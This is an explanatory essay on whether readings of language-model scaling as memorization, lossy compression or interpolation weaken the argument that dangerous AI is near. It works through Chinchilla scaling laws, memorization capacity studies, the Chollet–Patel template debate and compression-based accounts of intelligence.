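# Memorization, compression and interpolation: do these readings of AI scaling make dangerous AI less imminent?

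## The inference from scaling curves to dangerous AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get better at predicting text as developers give them more parameters, data and computing power. The improvement is regular enough that researchers can fit a formula to it and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before anyone trains it. Some people infer from these scaling curves that dangerously general AI is only a few years away. Critics mostly accept the curves but dispute what is improving. They argue that a model that predicts text better has memorized more of it, compressed it more faithfully, or become better at filling in the gaps between its training examples.

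### Tokens, loss and the two stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, a program runs through an enormous body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody writes down facts or rules for the model.

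Loss is the score in this exercise. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on the last word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after seeing the first three words. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, which is one bit, and a probability of one in twenty gives 3.0 nats. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens, and lower is better. Many of the sources call this quantity log-perplexity. Measured in bits, it is also the number of bits per token that an ideal compression program would need if it used the model's predictions, which is why Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor.

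A pretrained model only continues text. Developers then train it further, in large part through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. This stage produces reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reinforcement learning shapes what goes into that text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not measure any of this, because it describes the model before reinforcement learning begins.

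### The Chinchilla scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. Many words can follow "I really like", for example. The term with N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

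To test the law, Hoffmann and colleagues built a model named Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Putting those numbers in:

- 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083.
- 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.163.
- The loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats per token.

If the model has ten times as many parameters and trains on ten times as many tokens, the size term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, about 2.19, and the data term by 10^0.28, about 1.91. The reducible loss halves, from 0.247 to 0.124. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this halving requires a hundred times the computation. The total loss drops by only 6%, to 1.81. This means the model's uncertainty about each token falls, on average, from the equivalent of a choice among 6.9 equally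 likely tokens to a choice among 6.1.

The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of the dots in one of the original charts and found that the published formula did not fit them. One cause was rounding: the exponent 0.28 should have been 0.2849, which sounds trivial but inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was a software setting that stopped the fitting procedure too early, as a lead author of the original paper confirmed. Their own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The worked example then looks like this (sums rounded after adding):

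| | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants, 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| Published constants, ten times both | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| Corrected constants, 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| Corrected constants, ten times both | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.069 | 1.89 |

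With the corrected constants, the reducible loss falls by 56% instead of 50%. The individual constants are imprecise (the standard error on B is more than half of B), and researchers still disagree about how best to fit them. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the original paper's three fitting methods, the most widely adopted one. The overall regularity has held up better than the exact constants, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the key results hold under three different ways of counting the models' parameters.

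A more important limitation here is that the constants apply only to one kind of training text and one model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training about 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs made it about 3.7 times more efficient. The formula holds data quality and model design fixed, so it leaves out both gains.

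The formula also predicts only loss, in nats per token, from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. It doesn't predict abilities in areas such as chemistry or hacking, so separate tests are needed to find out what a lower loss is good for. An early test compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an older model that was four times larger and used the same amount of computation but was trained on far less text. The published formula gives Chinchilla a loss only about 0.06 nats per token lower, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that some of the texts they used to compare the two models' predictions may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set, so they put more weight on exams like MMLU.

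### Five premises

The argument from these curves to danger, called the scaling inference from here on, needs five premises:

1. The loss premise: loss falls predictably as models get more parameters and data.
2. The ability premise: lower loss brings more ability.
3. The generality premise: abilities gained by scaling carry over to tasks unlike those in training.
4. The danger premise: a sufficiently general system could do catastrophic harm.
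5. The date premise: present trends reach that level within a few years.

Few people defend all five steps in one place. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, clearly supports the early ones. He calls progress on training better compressors "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI", and he wants developers to agree on limits stated partly in terms of loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue all the way to the conclusion. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which "can then most likely build even smarter AIs", and they consider a slowdown urgent. On their account, the danger would remain even if pretraining loss stopped falling now.

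Of the five, the loss premise has the best support if it is read as a claim about parameters and data, not calendar years. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then about seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year. The Chinchilla formula could not have predicted this acceleration, since it has no term for how much a company will spend or how much its training methods will improve. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so,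 the faster decline is partly catching up, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate it in a straight line.

The ability premise is true but incomplete, because lower loss is not the only source of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models whose parameters are public, ability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as the best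 open models improve overall.

We also cannot tell from the loss which abilities a model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the loss axis. A loss of 1.8 therefore doesn't justify a confident forecast that dangerous abilities will appear, or that they won't.

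Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides suggestive evidence about the generality premise. Three of four measures of ability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, built from unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI tentatively offers one possible reason, which is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of setting. A critic of the generality premise would expect roughly this pattern, with gains where the training was and not elsewhere. However, this is only one measure, and ability on it was still rising steadily.

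Scaling curves have no bearing on the danger premise, which is a claim about what it takes to do great damage in the world. The date premise usually relies on trends other than loss, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that this length doubled about every three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025.

### Three deflationary readings

The most frequently cited critic is François Chollet, who devised ARC, a set of puzzles meant to be unlike anything in a model's training data. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarized in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, Chollet described the leading models as "interpolative databases" and argued that scaling laws rest on benchmarks that a system can solve by memorization. This objection does not apply to the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann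 and colleagues fitted to loss rather than benchmark scores, but it is a reasonable worry about the steps that come after the formula. Chollet's phrase also combines ideas that are better treated separately.

On the memorization reading, a model has stored information about particular training examples and learned little about the process that produced them. This would count against the generality premise, because a stored answer helps only with questions close to the original.

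On the lossy compression reading, training compresses the text of the internet into a much smaller space and discards some detail, so a lower loss means a more accurate copy. This reading challenges the ability premise, because having a more accurate copy of what people wrote is not obviously the same as being able to do what they did.

On the interpolation reading, a model produces answers that lie between known examples, in a sense of "between" that the critic has to specify. This is another objection to the generality premise, because it implies that a model of any size would fail at out-of-distribution tasks, meaning tasks that differ from the training data in some stated respect, such as length or subject.

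These readings are matters of degree, and Patel and Chollet partly agreed in the interview. Patel proposed that creativity might simply be interpolation in a space with enough dimensions, and that tighter compression forces a model to generalize. Chollet agreed that compression makes models generalize to some degree, but denied that this amounts to intelligence, by which he means the ability to master something new from very little data.

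Getting from a claim about how a model works ("it only memorizes") to a claim about harm and dates ("danger is far off") takes at least two further steps. One is that catastrophic harm requires something memorization cannot supply. Chollet himself allowed that memorization could automate many jobs, potentially most of today's, as long as the work stays the same from year to year. The summary expresses doubt that general AI is near, but adds that AI could transform the world without ever being general, and expects such systems to cause economic disruption more than catastrophe. The argument depends on that expectation, which evidence about how models store text cannot establish.

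The other step is that developers will not soon add whatever is missing. A proof that pretraining yields only memorization would not show what reinforcement learning adds, and Larsen and colleagues expect the remaining progress to come from reinforcement learning. Conversely, someone could reject all three deflationary readings, hold that models understand a great deal, and still think danger remote, because the money for larger training runs will run out or because capable systems will prove easy to control.

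## Memorization: what it means and how much a model can store

People who call a language model a memorizer may mean that it can recite its training text, or only that it solves familiar kinds of problems by familiar methods. The first would weaken the generality premise far more than the second, because a familiar method can work on new problems. Researchers use "memorization" in at least four senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

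### Four senses of the word

The most literal sense is verbatim memorization. Under a definition Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019, a model has memorized a string if it produces the second half when given the first half, picking the most probable token at each step. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, name repeated text in the training data as a key cause, and report that verbatim memorization is likely to get worse as models grow unless developers counteract it. Models can also reproduce a passage by combining several near-copies, so deleting exact duplicates only partly solves the problem.

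Recitation is an imperfect test, though. A model that can add will complete sums that appeared nowhere in its training data, and nearly any model will print "cat" a thousand times on request. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore defined unintended memorization, which is the information a model holds about a particular dataset beyond what it knows about the process that generated the data. They measure it by compression:

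$$\text{mem}_U(x) = H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat{\theta})$$

Here x is a piece of text, θ is a reference model that stands in for the true process, and θ̂ is the trained model being tested. H is the number of bits needed to encode x using the models after the bar. When both are available, the calculation uses whichever gives x the higher probability. If a sentence takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 70 with the trained model, the trained model has 30 bits of unintended memorization of that sentence. If it takes 100 bits with either model, the trained model has none, even if it can complete the sentence fluently.

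Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, instead measures memorization by the effect of removing one example from the training data. For a labeled photo, this means training a classifier many times with the photo and many times without it, then comparing how often the resulting classifiers label it correctly. The memorization score is the difference between the two success rates, so 95% with the photo and 20% without it gives 0.75. Feldman suggests treating an example as memorized if its score is above a threshold such as 0.5.

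Feldman then proved that an accurate learner sometimes has to do this. Imagine a collection of bird photos in which some species appear only once. Such a photo may be an outlier that no later photo will resemble, or it may show an uncommon species that will appear again. The learner can't tell which from one example, but storing the label will help it classify later photos if the species does reappear. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 categories, where the i-th most common category has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are the only one in their category, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. The theorem concerns idealized classifiers, not chatbots, but text also contains many rare cases. So proof that a model has stored individual examples doesn't show that it generalizes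 badly.

Chollet uses the term most broadly. For him, a model also memorizes when it stores a reusable method, which he calls a program template, and later applies it to new inputs. A template for long division works on numbers that nobody has divided before, so under the definition used by Morris and colleagues it would count mostly as generalization. Much of the confusion starts with this difference, because two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model "only memorizes".

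### Measuring capacity with random data

To find out how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained models on data with no patterns. Each training sequence was 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power 11, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. A trained model that predicts such a sequence better than chance must have stored something about it, because there is no rule to learn.

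They trained small models of the GPT-2 design, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of these sequences. After each run, they measured how much the model had stored by taking the total number of bits in the dataset and subtracting the number still needed to encode it with the model's help. The stored amount rose with the size of the dataset and then leveled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Their overall estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added bits store no data.

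These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. They also depend on the setup. A 2026 experiment, described below, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in a different small model.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. When the dataset was small, the models memorized its specific examples. Loss on unseen text rose just before the dataset held more information than a model could store, then began to fall after that point, a pattern known as double descent. Unintended memorization also declined after that point. One explanation they offer is that a model without enough room to store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads it to learn general patterns. With enough training text, the models completed passages from the training set almost exactly as often as passages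 they had never seen. They could still complete some passages because the text was predictable.

### What fits into 8 billion parameters

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter:

- The capacity is 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.
- They put the training text at about 7 terabytes, which is roughly 1,900 times the capacity.
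- Spread evenly, the capacity comes to one bit for every 520 tokens, or about one bit per page.

The 7-terabyte figure looks low for plain text. It works out to less than half a byte per token, and a typical token is several letters long, so the uncompressed text is probably tens of terabytes.

Even ideal compression would not make the corpus fit in the model. The Chinchilla fits put the unpredictable part of text at 1.7 to 1.8 nats per token (about 2.5 bits), so an ideal compression program would still need about 4.7 terabytes for the whole corpus. The estimate of the model's capacity relies on a constant from models of at most 20 million parameters, which may not hold for one 400 times larger. But the conclusion hardly depends on that constant. The model's parameters take up about 32 gigabytes, and even if every bit stored text, they would hold less than 1% of the compressed corpus.

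A separate test supports this. Morris and colleagues tried to use a model's loss on a passage to tell whether the passage was in its training data. They fitted a formula to their success rate and checked it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts that, for an average passage, this method does no better than guessing when a model is trained on more than about 100 tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter.

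So a language model is not a lookup table of its whole training corpus, but it can still store a lot of text. At 2.5 bits per token, 3.6 gigabytes could hold over 11 billion tokens, or more than 100,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. Famous passages fit easily, and so do the answers to popular tests. GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, has only 1,319 test questions. Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, is therefore a concern however large the corpus is.

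The capacity argument does not weaken Chollet's version of the memorization reading, because the model also has room for templates. If a template took 10,000 bits (a figure chosen only for illustration), the model could store nearly three million of them.

### Learning the rule with room to spare

Morris and colleagues' explanation of their text results might suggest that a model generalizes only when it runs out of room to memorize. Song and Ye (2026) tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* using division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained small models on half of all possible problems for a given prime number and tested them on the other half. A model can fit the training half by storing each answer, but it must learn something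 like the rule to pass the test.

Earlier work had found that models sometimes get every training problem right long before they get the test problems right, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye found that models with well over the capacity needed to store all the training answers still learned the rule immediately, so the delay does not appear as soon as a model can store them all.

Speed mattered more. They measured how long a model of each size took to learn the division rule, and how long a model of the same size took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Small models learned the rule faster than they could memorize, so they showed no delay. Memorization sped up more with size than rule learning did, and beyond a certain size the models memorized first and generalized later. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed almost perfectly ranked the sizes at which grokking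 began (a correlation of 0.988), but it was about 48% too high. Their fitted curves also predicted that with primes above roughly 168, which give larger datasets, no model of any size would consistently memorize first. They found exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at the three larger primes they tried.

Division modulo a prime follows an exact, compact rule, unlike most subjects people write about, so we can't infer much from these results about how a chatbot learns history or law. But they do show that a model with ample room to memorize may still learn the rule, even after it has memorized its examples, contrary to what is commonly inferred.

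### Chollet's templates and Patel's reply

Chollet set out the template view at length in a June 2024 interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel read out a GSM8K problem about a class of 30 students, of whom one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13, one-tenth are 11 and the rest are some other age. The task is to find how many are in the last group. The first three groups have 6, 10 and 3 students, which leaves 11. Patel thought that solving this takes reasoning, but Chollet called GSM8K "a memorization benchmark".

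Chollet's case rests on separating two things that people call reasoning. One is recognizing the type of problem, fetching a stored template (here, subtract the parts from the whole), putting in the new numbers and running it. The other is building a new program on the spot, from pieces of old ones, for a problem that no stored template fits. Chollet held that language models do the first and hardly ever the second. As evidence he cited the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message by a fixed number of places. He said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine. A model that had the general method could handle any shift. His other main evidence was that models did badly on his ARC puzzles, even though the puzzles are simple.

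Chollet also told Patel that people use templates a lot, and that a child who learns addition at school is memorizing a program. Patel objected that nobody says a child who can solve any algebra problem has "memorized algebra", and accused Chollet of using different words for the same skill in people and in machines.

That complaint is partly about labels, but Patel also gave a substantive reply, building on his point that compression forces a model to generalize. He argued that one program that serves many skills takes less room than a separate program for each, so models should acquire more general programs as they grow. The middle layers of the network might already be combining these programs to fit the problem at hand. On this view, general intelligence could simply be enough templates plus a way of recombining them. Chollet agreed that models store reusable pieces and express new programs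 in terms of old ones. But he thought this ability was limited, because a model is a smooth curve fitted to data and can generalize only close to that data. He thought going further would take an explicit search through possible programs, guided by a neural network.

*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* sides with Chollet and argues that Patel's view of intelligence as a patchwork of local generalizations is impoverished. It also points out that Chollet's deeper claim is about the world, which he thinks changes too much for any stock of templates to cover.

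The template view also has a weakness, because it can explain almost any success. Patel pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers by using a grammar book and a dictionary supplied in the prompt. Chollet replied that the model must have found the template somewhere in its vast training data. Chollet may be right, but this kind of reply can't be disproved unless someone can say in advance which tasks have no template.

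### Tests that alter familiar problems

One way to test the template view is to change a problem that models solve well but keep the reasoning the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). The simplest was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 is 63, not 62. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it got 98.2% of sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It mostly understood the instruction, since it could name the next number in base 9 about 90% of the time. Its score on predicting the output of short Python programs fell from 73.5% to 24.8% under rules that numbered list positions from one instead of zero.

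Merely reciting base-10 sums would have scored far below 38.6%, so GPT-4 had something more general, though unreliable. With 16 worked examples in the prompt and no change to its parameters, it reached 88.4% in base 9. That fits a model that has a usable method but needs examples to apply it reliably, which is hard to place on either side of Chollet's distinction.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They made harder versions by adding two more conditions. In another set, they added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one such question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

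| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Only the drop from the first column to the second would suggest contamination, and it is the weakest result. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that it isn't statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable. GPT-4o shows practically no drop. This agrees with a contamination check by the company Scale AI, which Patel brought up in the interview. The check found that many models had overfitted to GSM8K, but the leading ones had not.

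The irrelevant remarks caused far more errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues take these errors as a sign of pattern matching, in which a phrase like "five of them were smaller" triggers a subtraction. This explanation is plausible, and showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark generally didn't help. However, school problems rarely include irrelevant facts, and a solver who assumes every number matters would make the same mistake.

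The newest model in either study is o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, so neither study shows how models from 2025 and 2026 would score. Even within the 2024 results, brittleness varied widely. Adding two conditions to the problems cut Gemma2-9b-it's score roughly in half, while o1-preview did about as well as before. If o1-preview was using templates, it could combine them to solve longer problems without losing accuracy, which is a modest version of the recombination Patel had in mind.

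## Compression: whether predicting text well amounts to understanding it

A language model is far too small to hold an exact copy of its training text, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some argue that a model this small can predict so much text only by working out how the world described in the text behaves. Others argue that it holds a blurred copy of the text. Both arguments start from an exact relationship between predicting text and compressing it.

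### Arithmetic coding

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. In arithmetic coding, the sender divides the range from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability under the model. The share of the actual first token becomes the new range. The sender divides that range in the same way for the second token, and so on to the end of the text, then transmits a binary fraction within the final range. The receiver uses the model to make the same divisions and recovers the tokens one by one.

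For a text of four tokens, it might go like this:

| Token | Probability | Range after this token | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 2.00 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.59 | 0.15 |

The final range is 0.09 wide, the product of the four probabilities. Every binary fraction that begins 0.1000 lies between 0.5 and 0.5625, inside that range, so the four bits 1000 are enough to transmit the text.

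Encoding a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, and the total here is 3.47 bits. Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that, for long texts, arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of the total. The average number of bits per token is the model's loss in bits, so a model with a lower loss on a text can encode that text in fewer bits.

This kind of compression is lossless because the receiver can recover every character, but doing so requires both the model and the transmitted bits. The model alone holds only a partial, lossy record of its training text. Much of the dispute comes from confusing this record with the lossless compression.

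### Compression as intelligence, and the blurred copy

The idea that compression is intelligence goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal method of prediction. It considers every computer program whose output begins with the data seen so far and gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A program ten bits shorter therefore counts 1,024 times as much. The method predicts by taking a weighted vote of all these programs. Solomonoff later proved that if a computable process generates the data, the method's total expected error stays finite however long the data runs. The limit on that error depends on the length of the shortest program for the process. No computer can carry out the full method, because there is no general way to tell which programs produce the data and which run forever.

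Marcus Hutter combined this predictor with a rule for choosing actions to define an ideal agent called AIXI. In 2006 he also launched a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, on the theory that doing it well takes intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, applied the idea to neural networks in a 2023 talk. A good compressor given two datasets together saves space by using whatever they have in common. Sutskever argued that this is why training on unlabeled text helps with later tasks, and that training a large network is a practical, approximate search for short programs. You On AI Field Guide's *Intelligence as Compression* states the thesis more strongly, saying that a model that cannot memorize its corpus has to find the rules behind it. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that built that model thought of pretraining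 in much the same way.

The writer Ted Chiang made the opposing case in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. It opens with a photocopier that copied a floor plan of three rooms with different areas. In the copy, all three were labeled 14.13 square meters, because the original labels were similar enough that the machine stored only one and reused it. The error was hard to notice because the copy was sharp. Chiang thinks a chatbot's invented facts are errors of the same kind.

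Here are the two arguments step by step:

| Step | Compression as intelligence | The blurred copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting text well is the same task as encoding it in few bits. | A model is much smaller than its training text, so it keeps only an approximation. |
| 2 | The shortest encoding of rich data includes a description of the process that produced the data. | Where detail is missing, the model fills in something plausible from similar passages. |
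| 3 | Training gets close enough to the shortest encoding. | In prose, the filling-in looks like paraphrase, which people take as a sign of learning. |
| 4 | To have a usable description of the process is to understand it. | Fluent answers are therefore no evidence that the model understands. |

The first step is true in both columns. The conclusions are also compatible, because Chiang's is about what fluency proves, and a model could understand a subject even if its fluency doesn't prove it. The disagreement is over what a model loses when it discards detail. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the standard reply to Chiang, that discarding unimportant detail groups similar things together and so makes generalization possible. This is true of good lossy compression, but the photocopier also treated similar things as the same, and it discarded the detail that mattered.

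Chiang knew that compression can require understanding. He mentions Hutter's prize and gives the example of a file with a million worked sums, which is best compressed by discovering the rules of arithmetic and storing a calculator program. He objected that GPT-3 had not discovered these rules, since it often failed to add five-digit numbers. This part of the case is an empirical claim about a model from 2020, so it may not hold for later models.

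Chiang also proposed a test. If a model's output became good enough to train new models on, we should have confidence in its quality, though Chiang suspected this would take a major breakthrough. Four months later, Microsoft researchers described phi-1, a small programming model that did well for its size and was trained partly on textbook passages written by GPT-3.5. But Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models trains indiscriminately on the output of the last, rare cases disappear, as detail does in a copy of a copy. So model-written text can be good training material, but someone has to select it.

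### Pi, gzip and two students

Text with a short description can still be hard to predict, as the digits of pi show. A program of a few hundred bytes can print any number of them. But a predictor that can't calculate the digits can do no better than assign equal probability to all ten possibilities, which gives a loss of 3.32 bits per digit. A language model may have memorized the first few hundred digits, and after that its loss jumps to about this level. Yet the same model may be able to explain a formula for pi and write the program. A mathematician couldn't name the millionth digit on the spot either. A model can therefore have high loss on a text even if it knows the process that produced it, because using that knowledge can take more steps than a single prediction allows.

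The program gzip is a problem for the view that compressing text well amounts to understanding it. Gzip replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies and gives common symbols short codes. This shrinks Wikipedia text to about a third of its size, yet nobody thinks gzip understands Wikipedia. It also shrinks a file of pi's digits to less than half its size, but only because a text file uses eight bits for each digit when 3.32 would be enough. So if compression is a sign of understanding, it must be compression well beyond what simple regularities make possible, and nobody has said how much compression that is.

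Sutskever has used the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the murderer. Predicting the name seems to require following the plot. If there are ten equally likely suspects, a model that has solved the case needs 3.3 fewer bits to encode the name than one that guesses. At about 2.5 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes 250,000 bits, so solving the case reduces the total by about 0.001%. Real plots affect more than one word, but most of the loss still comes from ordinary word choice. A model could therefore have a very low average loss and never solve a case, or get much better at solving them with hardly any change in its loss.

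Two students could both get full marks on a test of multiplying three-digit numbers, one by memorizing a table of every product and the other by learning long multiplication. The table has 810,000 entries and takes about 2 megabytes at 20 bits each, while the instructions for long multiplication fit on a page. An examiner could tell the students apart only by asking about four-digit numbers or by measuring how much each had to store. Similarly, low loss on the training text doesn't show whether a model has memorized the text or learned a general way to predict it. Low loss on new text is better evidence of general learning, but only to the extent that the new text differs from the training text.

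Chiang points out that a student who recites a textbook word for word may have learned nothing, so we trust the student who rephrases it. A chatbot rephrases partly because it has no exact copy of the text, so we give it credit for a limitation. This is a good reason to distrust paraphrase as evidence of understanding, but lacking an exact copy doesn't rule out understanding, since a student who has learned long multiplication doesn't have a memorized table of answers either.

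### Pictures, sound and the size of the model

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested whether a text model can compress things that aren't text. They cut photographs into small grayscale patches, converted the pixel values into text characters, and did something similar with recordings of speech. They then compressed both by arithmetic coding, using predictions from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model built to test the scaling law. They did not train it any further.

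Chinchilla compressed the image patches to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla must have picked up regularities in each sample as it went along, such as the tendency of neighboring pixels to have similar brightness, since it can't have done this by recalling web pages about photographs. Small models that the researchers trained only on Wikipedia text made the images and audio larger. Describing Chinchilla as a blurred copy of the web is therefore at least incomplete, although detecting that neighboring pixels are similar falls far short of understanding a photograph.

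These figures leave out the size of the model, but the receiver needs the model to decompress the data. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test dataset was one gigabyte. With the model included, the compressed data is more than 140 times as large as the original. A model with 3.2 million parameters compressed Wikipedia text to about 18% of its original size, also counting the model.

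Whether a compression score should include the model's size depends on what the score is meant to measure. Hutter's prize counts the decompression program, since otherwise a contestant could hide all of Wikipedia inside it. But a model has to be stored only once, however much text it compresses. Chinchilla compressed the Wikipedia sample to 8.3% of its original size, saving about 0.92 gigabytes per gigabyte of text. At that rate, the savings would exceed the model's own 140 gigabytes after about 150 gigabytes of text, and its training text ran to several terabytes. Counting the model therefore doesn't refute the claim that it found real structure in text, but a one-gigabyte test can't show how much of the 140 gigabytes is structure and how much is stored detail.

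### Compression and test scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, asked whether models that compress text better also do better on tests. They compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area they collected around 100 million characters of text, using web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for programming and papers for mathematics. They chose recent text to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. Because models split text into tokens differently, they measured compression in bits per character and gave every model the same amount of context.

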